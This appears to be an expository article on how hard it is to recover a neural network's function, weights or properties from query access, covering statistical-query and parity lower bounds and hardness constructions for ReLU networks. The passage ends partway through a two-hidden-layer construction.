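# Computational limits on recovering global structure from query access to neural networks

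## What does it mean to recover a network's global structure from queries?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets using data. Its designers specify how it learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), so a trained network comes with no description of what it computes. One way to find out is to run it on inputs and study the outputs. Computational learning theory, a branch of theoretical computer science, studies which facts about an unknown function an investigator can work out from a given kind of questioning in a feasible amount of time. The field grew out of Leslie Valiant's 1984 paper "A Theory of the Learnable". Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, surveys four decades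 of the field's algorithms and its proofs that some problems have no efficient algorithm.

Global structure means any fact about a network's behaviour or mechanism over its whole input space, including the function it computes, its weights, the inputs it depends on, and whether it ever does a given thing. For example, whether a bank's loan model ever uses the applicant's postcode is a global fact, while why it refused one particular application is a local one. Grohe, Standke and colleagues (2026) formalise this distinction in *Recursive querying of neural networks via weighted structures*. A question about a network may take a particular input as a parameter, but if it takes none, it concerns the behaviour of the network as a whole. Interpretability researchers and outside auditors want global facts for safety reasons, while companies that sell access to a model worry that customers could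 extract them.

### ReLU networks

Most of the theorems concern ReLU networks. Each hidden unit in such a network multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. This cut-off is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The output layer takes a weighted sum of the hidden units without a cut-off. Here is a network with two inputs and one hidden layer of two units:

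f(x₁, x₂) = 3·ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

On the input (1, 1), both units output 1, and the network outputs 3 − 2 = 1. On (0, 2), the unit with output weight 3 receives −2 and outputs 0, while the other unit outputs 1, so the network outputs −2. The units switch on at the lines x₂ = 2x₁ and x₁ + x₂ = 1, which divide the plane into four cells. Within each cell, f is linear. Around (1, 1), where both units are on, f is 4x₁ − 5x₂ + 2. Deeper networks feed one hidden layer into the next, and language models contain similar blocks alongside attention modules, which carry information between positions in the text.

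### Access models

An access model specifies what an investigator may ask and what they get back. The weakest one relevant here is the statistical query model. The investigator chooses a function of an input and its output, and receives the average of that function over the input distribution, correct to within a stated error called the tolerance. A correlational statistical query is a restricted form that returns only the average of the output multiplied by a chosen function of the input. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents statistical queries as a model of algorithms that use data through stable averages. Some idealised forms of gradient descent, the standard training method, fit that description.

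With random examples, the investigator receives inputs drawn from the distribution, each with the network's output. Anyone with enough examples can estimate the averages, so random examples are at least as strong as statistical queries. They are stronger for learning parities, which are functions that indicate whether an odd or even number of bits in a hidden subset are on. Servedio's survey recounts Michael Kearns's proof that no algorithm can learn parities efficiently from statistical queries, although it is possible from random examples.

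A label query returns a function's output on an input the investigator chooses. Suppose a function of 1,000 bits depends on only three of them. Given two inputs with different outputs, the investigator can flip half of the bits where they differ, see which half accounts for the change in output, and repeat with that half. This finds one relevant bit in about ten queries. When the investigator has only random examples from an arbitrary distribution, Servedio knows of no method faster than brute force, which here means searching about 166 million possible triples.

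A gradient query returns the slopes of the output at a chosen point, one for each input coordinate. For the two-unit network at (1, 1), these are 4 and −5. In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) observe that a single gradient reveals every weight of a linear model, and they report that gradient queries reduce the number of queries needed by roughly a factor of d, the number of input coordinates, compared with label queries. The advantage is only in the number of queries, because label queries can also be used to compute gradients. For example, moving from (1, 1) to (1.01, 1) raises the output from 1 to 1.04, so the slope in the first coordinate is 4. The learning algorithm in *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* (2021) computes each gradient this way, with about d label queries, at points far enough from any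 place where a unit switches.

An investigator can also intervene on activations by running the network on an input, overwriting the value of a hidden unit and observing the output. Interpretability researchers call this patching. For example, on input (1, 1), holding the unit with output weight −2 at zero changes the output from 1 to 3. Full access to the weights, or white-box access, includes every kind of access described so far, since anyone with the weights can run and alter the network at will.

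Policy documents use coarser terms. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes black-box, grey-box and white-box access. Black-box access is limited to outputs, while grey-box access adds some internals, such as activations or logits (the scores a model computes for its possible outputs before turning them into probabilities).

### Recovery targets

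An investigator might want to recover any of five things, listed here from least to most demanding. The first is the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether the output ever exceeds 10. The second is the list of inputs that matter. The third is a program that imitates the network's function to within a small error. The fourth is a readable surrogate, a simpler model such as a small decision tree that people can follow. The fifth is the weights themselves. This order is rough, because the weights provide a perfect imitation but no readable summary, and a good imitation can leave a yes-or-no question open if the behaviour in question is rare.

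Input–output behaviour never determines the weights completely. In the two-unit network, multiplying the weights inside the first ReLU by 10 and dividing its output weight by 10 turns the unit into 0.3·ReLU(20x₁ − 10x₂) but leaves the function unchanged. Swapping the two units also leaves the function unchanged. Positive rescaling and reordering are the two standard symmetries of ReLU networks, and "recovering the weights" always means recovering them up to these symmetries.

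Whether the function determines everything else depends on the network. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, proved that every architecture whose input and hidden layers have at least two units has a whole region of weight settings where the function does determine everything else. They also constructed regions where further redundancy remains even though no smaller version of the network could compute the same function. Even the number of layers can differ between networks that compute the same function. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) gives the pair ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)) and ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1). Both output 0 for negative x, x between 0 and 1, and 1 for larger x, but the first has two hidden layers and the second has one. Attention allows still more freedom. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry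 in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, show that multiplying one of its weight matrices by any invertible matrix, and another by the inverse, leaves the output unchanged. Anyone explaining a network's mechanism from its behaviour alone therefore has several equally good candidates to choose from.

### Queries, computing time and accuracy

The number of queries and the computing time are separate resources. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied both resources, along with the depth of access. Queries and computing power mattered more than access to internals for estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups, but access was decisive for catching a developer who answers a query with the response to a different input.

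An information limit applies when the answers to the queries do not contain enough information to determine the fact sought. *The Query Channel* (2026) derives such a limit for methods that explain a prediction by masking parts of the input. If the explanation needs more detail than the masked queries can carry, no amount of computation can recover it. A computational limit applies when the answers contain enough information, but no feasible computation can extract the fact.

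The gap between them can be enormous. Take all yes-or-no networks that 1,000 bits suffice to describe, of which there are at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰. A standard bound in Servedio's survey gives the number of random examples that suffice to single out a good candidate:

m = (1/ε)·(ln(number of candidates) + ln(1/δ))

Here ε is the permitted error and δ the permitted chance of failure. With both at 0.01, about 70,000 examples are enough. With 99 per cent probability, any candidate that fits them all is wrong on at most 1 per cent of inputs. But finding one by trial could require checking up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates. Theorists can prove limits on the number of statistical queries unconditionally, but proofs that computing time is the obstacle rest on unproven assumptions, such as the security of a cryptographic scheme. This is because an efficient search for a fitting candidate would exist if P equalled NP.

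By convention, a task is feasible if the resources it requires are polynomial in the problem size n, meaning that some fixed power of n bounds them. Resources that outgrow every fixed power of n are superpolynomial. At a billion steps a second, an algorithm that takes n³ steps needs a thousandth of a second for n = 100 and one second for n = 1,000. One that takes n to the power log₂ n steps, a mild case of superpolynomial growth, needs about five hours for n = 100 and some 25 trillion years for n = 1,000.

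The guarantees are also worst-case. An algorithm learns a class of networks only if it succeeds on every member, so a hardness theorem means that every efficient algorithm fails on at least one network in the class. It does not establish whether the networks that training produces are among the hard ones.

Accuracy, by contrast, is an average. For yes-or-no functions, the error of a hypothesis h is the probability that h(x) differs from f(x) when x is drawn from a given distribution. For numerical outputs, *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Gollakota and colleagues, 2022) uses the average squared difference, with every input coordinate drawn independently from a bell curve. For safety questions, a small average error can be misleading. If a network misbehaves on one input in a million, a program that matches it on all other inputs but never misbehaves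 has an error of only 0.000001, yet it would wrongly suggest that the network never misbehaves.

### Proper and improper learning

A proper learner must state its answer in a prescribed form, while an improper learner may return any program that runs efficiently. Whether learning is feasible can depend on this requirement. One example is the class of rules of the form "at least one of these three checklists is satisfied in full", over n on–off facts. Servedio presents a proof that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn such rules from random examples and return three checklists, unless NP-complete problems have efficient randomised solutions, which few theorists believe. But a method that goes back to Valiant learns the same rules in polynomial time if it may instead return a long list of conditions that must all hold, each requiring at least one of up to three facts. With n = 100, there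 are up to 8 million possible conditions of this kind.

Both answers can predict well, but a person could read the rule only from the three checklists. An improper learner may return a program that itself needs explaining, so improper learning is more useful for copying or predicting a network than for understanding it. Requiring the output to take a particular form helps only if people can read that form, and a proper learner for ReLU networks returns another ReLU network. Hardness results for improper learning are still relevant to understanding, because they also rule out learning any readable answer of the same accuracy that a computer could evaluate efficiently.

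### Terms for the inside of a network

A feature direction is a direction in an input or activation space (the space of values a layer's units can take) along which a network responds to one property, such as a text being in French. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) models the activations on any input as a sum of such directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature.

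Superposition occurs when a space has more feature directions than dimensions. Some of the directions then overlap, so a reading along one also picks up others. Barez and colleagues still consider it a hypothesis for large language models.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers propose as the mechanism behind one behaviour. To isolate the circuit, they often fix everything outside it at values such as zero or an average, as *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes. They then check whether the behaviour remains.

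A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to express another network's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. Training penalises both reconstruction error and the use of many features at once, in the hope that each feature will match one recognisable property.

### Local and aggregated probing

Local probing examines a network closely around one input. LIME and KernelSHAP, two common methods for explaining single predictions, do this by masking random parts of an input and fitting a simple formula to the resulting outputs. Aggregated probing keeps only the average over many inputs. The table shows each access model applied to the two-unit network above, along with the target it serves most directly.

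| Access model | One request and its answer | Kind of probing | Target it serves most directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical query | Average of f(x)·x₁ over the input distribution, within the tolerance | Aggregated | Inputs that matter, if they leave a trace in averages |
| Random example | The input (0, 2) arrives with the output −2 | Single points, usually pooled | A program that imitates the function |
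| Label query | f(1, 1) = 1 | Local around a chosen input, or spread widely | Inputs that matter; a readable surrogate |
| Gradient query | Slopes 4 and −5 at (1, 1) | Local | Weights, up to symmetry |
| Intervention on activations | With one unit held at zero on (1, 1), the output is 3 | Local, or aggregated over a data set | Yes-or-no claims about mechanism |
| Full weights | All eight weights and biases | Neither: a complete description | Weights at once; the other targets still take computation |

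## Why can averages over many inputs miss what a model computes?

Consider a ReLU network with two on–off inputs, coded as 1 and 0:

f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + 4·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The parity of two bits, x₁ and x₂, is −1 when exactly one bit is on and 1 otherwise. Its average is 0 over all four possible inputs, and it is still 0 when either bit is held fixed at on or off. An investigator who compared only these averages would conclude that neither bit matters, although together they determine the output completely. Only an average that involves both bits at once reveals the parity. For a parity on an unknown subset of 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ possible subsets, and no choice of averages avoids a search of roughly that scale.

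### The statistical query model

Kearns, in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries* (1998), wanted learning algorithms that could cope with wrong labels. He therefore barred them from looking at individual examples and allowed them only averages, which a few errors barely disturb. A statistical query in his model is a pair (q, τ). The query function q takes an input x and its label y = f(x), and returns a number between −1 and 1 (in Kearns's original version, 0 or 1). The answer may be any number v within the tolerance τ of the true average:

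|v − E[q(x, f(x))]| ≤ τ

where E is the average over the input distribution. The investigator may choose each query in the light of earlier answers, but cannot count on the errors being random, because any value in the permitted range is a legitimate answer. An efficient algorithm makes polynomially many queries, each quick to evaluate, and 1/τ must also be polynomial. Without that last condition the model would be pointless, since the decimal places of one perfectly exact average can encode a whole function.

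Many standard procedures fit this description. In gradient descent, the slope of the average loss is the average of the slopes on individual examples, so each step uses only averages. Boix-Adserà, in *Average-case statistical query algorithms*, counts one query per weight per step and treats the noise in each update as the tolerance. Training a million weights for 100,000 steps then takes 10¹¹ queries. Moment methods use averages of products of coordinates, and principal component analysis needs only products of pairs. Feldman, Grigorescu and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Algorithms and a Lower Bound for Detecting Planted Cliques*, add k-means, simulated annealing and several other methods to the list. They note that about 1/τ² random examples are enough to answer a query with tolerance τ, or roughly a million examples for a tolerance of 0.001.

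Stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using a few examples at a time, is strictly speaking outside the statistical query model, although a noisy variant is inside it (Reyzin, 2020, *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms*). Some averages are also outside the model. For example, the average change in output when one input bit flips is not a statistical query, because each term uses the network's output at two related inputs.

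### The parity lower bound

In the proof, each bit is 1 when off and −1 when on. The parity of a subset S, written χ_S(x), is then the product of the bits in S. There are 2ⁿ parities on n bits, counting the empty subset, whose parity is always 1. Inputs are uniform, so every bit is an independent fair coin flip.

Take any query function q. Because y can only be 1 or −1, q splits exactly into two parts:

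q(x, y) = a(x) + y·b(x)

with a(x) = (q(x, 1) + q(x, −1))/2 and b(x) = (q(x, 1) − q(x, −1))/2. The average of a(x) does not involve the network at all, so anyone who knows the input distribution can compute it without asking. Everything the answer reveals about f comes from the average of f(x)·b(x), which is a correlational query. Suppose, for example, that an investigator asks how often bit 1 is on while the output is −1. The true answer is ½ if f is the parity of bit 1 alone and 0 if f is the constant 1. For every other parity it is exactly ¼.

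Few parities can stand out in this way because different parities are uncorrelated. Lin (2022) gives a short argument for this in *Lower Bounds in Statistical Query model*. In the product of χ_S and χ_T, where T is a different subset, any bit in both subsets appears twice and cancels because its square is 1. This leaves the product of the bits that belong to only one subset. There is at least one such bit, and it is equally likely to be 1 or −1 whatever the others are, so the product averages to 0.

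The parities therefore behave like 2ⁿ perpendicular axes of length 1 in the space of all functions on n bits. The average of b(x)·χ_S(x), called a Fourier coefficient, is the coordinate of b along one axis. Parseval's identity is Pythagoras's theorem for these coordinates:

Σ_S (E[b(x)·χ_S(x)])² = E[b(x)²] ≤ 1

The squares of the coefficients add up to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² of the coefficients can be larger than τ in size. Therefore, at most 1/τ² parities can change the answer by more than the tolerance τ.

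Suppose every query receives the answer E[a(x)]. This answer is legitimate for all but at most 1/τ² parities, so each query rules out at most that many. Identifying the right parity therefore takes at least (2ⁿ − 1)·τ² queries. With 100 bits and a tolerance of 0.001, there are about 1.27 × 10³⁰ parities, and each query eliminates at most a million. The investigator then needs about 1.27 × 10²⁴ queries, which would take about 40 million years at a billion queries per second.

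The result also does not depend on unlucky answers. For a randomly chosen parity, the chance is less than one in ten trillion that any of the 10¹¹ queries in the training run above has a true answer noticeably different from E[a(x)]. In his proof, Kearns shows that for any fixed 0-or-1 query, the variance of the true answer across all parities is at most 1/2ⁿ⁺². For 100 bits, the standard deviation is therefore at most about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶, so the true answers for almost all parities agree to about 14 decimal places.

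### What the bound rules out

Accepting an approximation instead of the exact subset does not help much. By Parseval's identity, any program h proposed as an imitation can agree with at most a million of the parities on more than 50.05 per cent of inputs (a correlation of 0.001). For nearly all the remaining candidates, h does little or no better than a coin flip. Averages also fail to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether the subset includes bit 7. Half of all parities include it, and a trillion queries for averages rule out almost none of either half. Two label queries, on inputs that differ only in bit 7, would answer the question.

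A finer tolerance makes each query more informative but requires more samples to answer it. Reyzin presents a version of the bound for algorithms that answer queries by averaging samples. The total number of samples they use must be at least proportional to the number of uncorrelated functions, so for 100-bit parities it is still on the order of 10³⁰.

Knowing that the parity involves only a few bits does help. The table gives the bound for 100 bits at a tolerance of 0.001.

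| Bits in the hidden parity | Candidate parities | Minimum number of queries |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 161,700 | No useful bound |
| 10 | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 17 million |
| 20 | 5.4 × 10²⁰ | 540 trillion |
| Any number | 1.27 × 10³⁰ | 1.27 × 10²⁴ |

An investigator can find a parity of three bits out of 100 by testing all 161,700 candidates, but partly correct guesses don't help narrow the search. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) notes that no polynomial of degree below k has any correlation with a parity of k bits. Someone looking for a ten-bit parity could therefore check every group of up to nine bits, and the true correlation would be zero each time.

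Small networks can compute these functions. Lin constructs a ReLU network with one hidden layer and at most 3(k + 1) units that computes any given parity of k bits, so 303 units are enough for the parity of all 100 bits. But the argument depends on the input distribution. In Lin's example, the relevant bits are always 1 and the others are random, so averaging each coordinate reveals the relevant bits without using the labels.

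### Statistical query dimension

The proof used only one property of parities, that there are very many of them and they are uncorrelated. Avrim Blum and colleagues turned this into a general measure in 1994. Reyzin defines the statistical query dimension of a class of yes-or-no functions, under a given input distribution, as the largest number d such that the class contains d functions with

|E[fᵢ(x)·fⱼ(x)]| ≤ 1/d for every pair i ≠ j

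The functions may now be slightly correlated, so Parseval's identity no longer applies directly. A proof by Balázs Szörényi, which Reyzin reproduces for correlational queries, uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality instead. Suppose that m of the functions each have a correlation of at least τ with a query function h. Then h has a correlation of at least mτ with their sum. This correlation cannot exceed the length of the sum, and because the functions are nearly perpendicular, the square of that length is at most m + m²/d. Rearranging gives m ≤ d/(dτ² − 1), or about 1/τ² when d is large. The same limit holds for negative correlations, so learning takes at least about (dτ² − 1)/2 queries. For 100-bit parities this gives 6 × 10²³, half the number from the direct proof.

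The same difficulty applies to any class of functions that contains enough parities. A decision tree with 1,023 branching nodes can compute the parity of any ten bits by testing one bit at each of ten levels. Over 1,000 input bits, there are 2.6 × 10²³ such parities. At a tolerance of 0.001, an investigator would therefore need more than 10¹⁷ queries to find the right tree. Averages can thus fail to recover a network's function even when a decision tree of moderate size would reproduce it perfectly. *Computational Complexity in Property Testing* (2025) adapts Szörényi's argument to the problem of estimating how far a function is from having a given property, so the difficulty also affects investigators who don't need the whole function.

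A small dimension guarantees that an investigator can do somewhat better than chance, because some function in a short list must correlate noticeably with the target. But Reyzin gives a class of functions where the investigator can get no further. Each function outputs "true" if the first bit is on, and otherwise outputs a hidden parity of the input. Always guessing "true" is right on about 75 per cent of uniform inputs, but doing better requires learning the parity. Similarly, an imitation could match a model on three quarters of inputs and still provide no information about what the model does when a particular condition is absent.

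### Correlational and full queries

Correlational queries are as powerful as full statistical queries for yes-or-no functions when the input distribution is known. This follows from the split at the start of the parity proof, and Reyzin credits the observation to Bshouty and Feldman. But if the algorithm has to work for every input distribution, half-spaces, which classify inputs by which side of a flat boundary they fall on, are learnable from full statistical queries but not from correlational ones.

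The equivalence also fails for real-valued outputs, even when the distribution is known. The split worked because there were only two possible labels, and a straight line fits any two points. With more possible outputs, q(x, y) can depend on y in ways that no formula a(x) + y·b(x) captures. Suppose that a network's output has the sign of a hidden parity and a size of 3 when bit 7 is on and 1 when it is off. Correlational queries have the same problem as before, because the unpredictable sign cancels in the averages. But a full query can measure how often the size is 3 while bit 7 is on, which reveals that bit 7 matters, although the parity remains hidden.

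Correlational queries still matter because training with squared error uses only these. If g is the network in training and f the target, the slope of (g(x) − f(x))² with respect to a weight w is 2(g(x) − f(x))·∂g/∂w, so the target enters only through its product with a function of x. With absolute error, the slope depends on whether g(x) is above or below f(x), so its average is not in general a correlational query. *The Optimality of Polynomial Regression for Agnostic Learning under Gaussian Marginals* (2021) defines a separate dimension for correlational queries and uses it for some of its bounds on real-valued functions. Such a bound is weaker evidence of difficulty than a bound for full queries, because squaring the output or transforming it in some other way might still reveal the answer.

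### Gaussian elimination

An investigator with individual examples instead of averages can find a parity quickly. Code the bits as 0 and 1 again, and let sᵢ be 1 if bit i belongs to the hidden subset and 0 if not. Each example then gives a linear equation in the unknowns s₁, …, sₙ, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Here are three examples on three bits:

- input (1, 1, 0) with label 1, so s₁ + s₂ = 1
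- input (0, 1, 1) with label 1, so s₂ + s₃ = 1
- input (1, 1, 1) with label 0, so s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0

Subtracting the first equation from the third gives s₃ = 1. The second then gives s₂ = 0, and the first gives s₁ = 1, so the hidden subset consists of bits 1 and 3. For 100 bits, 110 random examples determine the subset with probability above 99.9 per cent, and solving the equations takes about a million elementary steps.

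The parity bound therefore applies to algorithms that work through averages, not to all computation. It does not apply to Gaussian elimination, which combines exact labels from different examples, because statistical queries do not return exact labels. In 2013, Feldman and colleagues knew of no other algorithm without a statistical counterpart. Reyzin later listed only variants of Gaussian elimination, hashing and bucketing as exceptions.

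### Parities with noise

Solving the equations works reliably only if every label is correct. If the third label above were 1 instead of 0, the same steps would give the subset containing only bit 2, which shares nothing with the right answer. If each label is wrong with a probability of 10 per cent, a batch of 100 equations is entirely correct about once in 38,000 attempts, so an investigator could keep trying new batches. With 1,000 bits and 1,000 equations, it happens about once in 6 × 10⁴⁵ attempts. Averages tolerate noise much better, because the same noise shrinks every correlation to 80 per cent of its true value, and the investigator can correct for that. Kearns proved that any class learnable efficiently from statistical queries remains learnable when labels are randomly wrong, at any noise rate below one half.

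Noise can matter even when a trained network always gives the same output for the same input. If the network follows a parity on 90 per cent of inputs and does something else on the rest, some of the equations an investigator uses to find the parity will be wrong. These errors are patterned, not random. Under uniform inputs this matters less than one might expect, because, as *Verifiable quantum advantage in extremely low depth* (2026) explains, known methods reduce the problem with patterned errors to the one with random errors.

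No one has found an efficient algorithm for noisy parities. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman's method adds together examples that agree on a block of bits, which cancels the block but makes each sum noisier. Reyzin reports that its running time on n bits is 2 to a power proportional to n/log n, only slightly better than exponential. When the parity involves only k of the n bits, *Constructive Approximation* reports algorithms that run in time n to the power ck for some c below 1. These are faster than brute force, but the exponent still grows in proportion to k.

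*Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) calls this difficulty a foundational assumption in cryptography, used in schemes that include public-key encryption. The usual form, stated in *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026), is that no randomised polynomial-time algorithm recovers a random hidden subset with constant probability. This is a conjecture, whereas Kearns proved his bound for averages. Conjectures about computing time can be false. In October 2026, Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which implied that a standard logic problem takes exponential time.

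Lattice reduction can similarly recover some real-valued functions that averages miss. A lattice is the set of all whole-number combinations of a few vectors, and algorithms such as LLL, from 1982, find short vectors in it. Suppose a network outputs cos(2π·w·x), where w is a hidden vector with d coordinates and the inputs x follow a bell curve. If the cosine oscillates fast enough, averages reveal almost nothing about w. But inverting the cosine on a single example gives w·x up to a sign and an unknown whole number. Any d + 1 inputs satisfy a linear relation, and applying that relation to the inverted outputs gives one equation whose unknowns are all whole numbers. LLL can solve this equation in polynomial time, and ordinary linear equations then give w. However, the outputs must be accurate to a number of digits that grows with d, and a standard 64-bit floating-point number carries only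 about 16.

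## Which neural networks are hard to learn from averages or random examples?

The parity bound applies to functions of bits, but most neural networks take real numbers. To study whether learning is still hard with real inputs, theorists usually assume normally distributed inputs and noiseless outputs, and use mean squared error. If the weights could be arbitrarily large, hardness would follow immediately, because two ReLU units with steep enough slopes turn nearly every real number into a bit. Theorists therefore require the weights to be at most polynomially large in the number of inputs.

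### One hidden layer

In 2020, two groups independently proved that networks with one hidden layer are hard to learn from correlational queries. Goel, Gollakota and colleagues (2020), in *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using Gradient Descent*, used networks that resemble parities. The smallest has four hidden units:

f(x₁, x₂) = [ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂)] / √2

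Its output is √2 times the smaller of |x₁| and |x₂|, with a plus sign if x₁ and x₂ have the same sign and a minus sign if they differ. The general version picks k of the d inputs and has one hidden unit for each of the 2ᵏ ways of putting plus or minus signs in front of them. The output weight is positive if the number of minus signs is even and negative if it is odd. (For ReLU units, k must be even, because for larger odd k the units cancel out.)

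If two such networks use different sets of k inputs, some input belongs to one set but not the other. Reversing that input's sign reverses the output of one network and leaves the other unchanged. Both signs are equally likely under a bell curve, so the product of the two outputs averages to exactly zero.

With 1,000 inputs and k = 10, there are 2.6 × 10²³ such networks, each with 1,024 hidden units. Their mean squared output is about 2.1, so a program that always outputs zero approximates them poorly. By the same argument as for parities, a correlational query with a tolerance of 0.001 rules out at most about two million of them, so finding the right one takes more than 10¹⁷ queries. In general, for networks with d inputs and m hidden units, the number of queries grows as d to a power proportional to log m, unless the tolerance is extremely small.

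Training with squared error uses only correlational queries, so the bound applies to gradient descent on a network of any architecture, including one much larger than the target. Goel and colleagues point out that stochastic gradient descent can simulate any polynomial-time learning algorithm, so an unconditional bound for it would prove P ≠ NP.

Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms and SQ Lower Bounds for PAC Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks*, proved a stronger bound, in which the exponent is proportional to the number of hidden units itself. They start from a network on two inputs whose positive and negative output weights cancel in every low-order average. Here is an example with eight ReLU units, two for each absolute value:

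F(x₁, x₂) = |x₁| + |x₂| − |x₁ + x₂|/√2 − |x₁ − x₂|/√2

The product of F with any polynomial of degree up to three averages to zero. The general construction has 2k units and has the same property for every polynomial of degree below k. To hide the network, the construction replaces x₁ and x₂ with the input's coordinates along two perpendicular directions that span a random plane in d-dimensional space. The correlation between two such networks is on the order of the k-th power of the alignment between their planes. In 10,000 dimensions, the alignment between two random planes is typically about 0.02, so for k = 10 this power is about 10⁻¹⁷.

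Both results leave open whether other statistical queries would do better, and for real-valued outputs they sometimes do. One example is learning Hermite polynomials, a standard family of polynomials that are uncorrelated under the bell curve. The number of correlational queries needed to find one of degree ℓ in d variables grows as d to a power proportional to ℓ, but Goel and colleagues cite algorithms that learn them much faster with other statistical queries. Their own bound for full statistical queries is for a different problem, where full queries have no advantage over correlational ones because the network's output sets the probability of a random yes-or-no label.

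### The Vempala–Wilmes obstacle

An observation in *Gradient Descent for One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Vempala and Wilmes, 2018) made a full bound for noise-free, real-valued networks seem out of reach. Suppose there are a million networks, and any two give different outputs on a random input with probability 1. The investigator assigns each network its own number, evenly spaced from 0 to 1. The query function q(x, y) returns the number of the network that outputs y on input x.

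If the target's number is 0.37, q returns 0.37 on every example, so the average is also 0.37. With a tolerance of 0.05, the answer leaves about 100,000 candidates. The investigator renumbers those and asks again, and after six queries in total only the target remains. The number of queries grows logarithmically with the number of candidates, however uncorrelated they are.

Two networks hidden in different random planes give the same output on a random input with probability zero, because wherever both are linear, their slopes lie in different planes. Therefore, no lower bound on the number of unrestricted queries can hold for this family.

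This method is impractical because the query function has no short description, and evaluating it on a single example could mean checking every candidate. But it shows that the statistical query model is too permissive when outputs are exact real numbers. Vempala and Wilmes therefore restricted the queries, proving bounds for queries that change only gradually with the output, for outputs with added random noise, and for correlational queries.

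*On the Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* (Song, Vempala and colleagues, 2017) introduced the restriction to gradual queries. Its hard networks have one hidden layer and output a wave-like function of the sum of an unknown subset of the inputs. Any learner limited to gradual queries of moderate tolerance needs exponentially many to learn these networks. The restriction is unnecessary if the outputs have finite precision. Song and colleagues also trained networks on such targets with stochastic gradient descent. Beyond a threshold that depended on the sharpness of the units and the number of inputs, the trained networks did no better than a constant function.

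### The Daniely–Vardi lift

In 2022, Chen and colleagues avoided the obstacle by using networks whose outputs often agree. They built on Daniely and Vardi's 2021 technique for turning a hard-to-learn function of bits into a hard-to-learn network on Gaussian inputs.

Let f be a function of bits with outputs between 0 and 1, such as a parity. The obvious way to apply it to real numbers is to replace each coordinate with 1 if it is positive and 0 if it is negative, and then compute f. Under a bell curve the resulting bits are fair coin flips. But a ReLU network is continuous, so it cannot jump from 0 to 1. The lift uses two simple functions of one coordinate, each of which a few ReLU units can compute:

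- N₁(t) is 0 for t below −δ and 1 for t above δ, and rises in a straight line in between.
- N₂(t) is 1 when |t| is at most δ and 0 when |t| is at least 2δ, and falls in a straight line in between.

N₁ is an approximate sign function, and it goes wrong only within δ of zero. N₂ is a penalty for inputs in that ambiguous zone. The lifted network subtracts the penalties before a final ReLU:

F(z) = ReLU( f(N₁(z₁), …, N₁(z_d)) − N₂(z₁) − … − N₂(z_d) )

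Suppose that f is 1 when exactly one of two bits is on, and that δ = 0.01. Here are three inputs whose true bits are 1 and 0:

| Input z | Values passed to f | Total penalty | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, −1.3) | 1 and 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.8, −0.015) | 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0.8, −0.004) | 1 and 0.3 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, f receives a value that is not a bit, but the penalty is large enough to make the output zero whatever f returns. The output therefore always equals ReLU(f(true bits) − penalty).

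Because of this, someone who has only examples of f can make examples of F. Given bits x and the label f(x), they draw a random size for each coordinate from the bell curve and make it positive where the bit is 1 and negative where it is 0. This z has exactly the right distribution, and they can compute F(z) from f(x) and the penalties without knowing f itself. They can then run any learner for the lifted networks on these examples. To predict f on new bits, they generate a matching z and use the learner's prediction. Therefore, if f is hard to learn, F must be too.

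With 100 coordinates and δ = 0.0001, only about 1.6 per cent of inputs incur any penalty and the steepest part of N₁ has a slope of 5,000, so the construction does not need enormous weights.

The lifted network needs two more hidden layers than f, one for N₁ and N₂ and one for the final ReLU. A parity takes one hidden layer, so its lifted version has three. Daniely and Vardi used the lift to show that networks with three hidden layers are hard to learn from random examples if local pseudorandom generators exist. These are functions that stretch a short random string into a longer one that looks random, with each output bit depending on only a few input bits.

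### Two hidden layers

Chen and colleagues saved a layer by using the fact that a parity depends only on how many bits in the hidden subset are on. They add up one term for each possible odd count. Each term has to be zero when the actual count differs from that term's count or when any coordinate is in the ambiguous zone. If a single layer can enforce both conditions, the network no longer needs separate layers for the parity and the final ReLU.

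Their method resembles the inclusion–exclusion formula for counting overlapping sets. With two coordinates and penalties s₁ and s₂, take any function ψ and form

ψ(s₁, s₂) − ψ(1, s₂) − ψ(s₁, 1) + ψ(1, 1)

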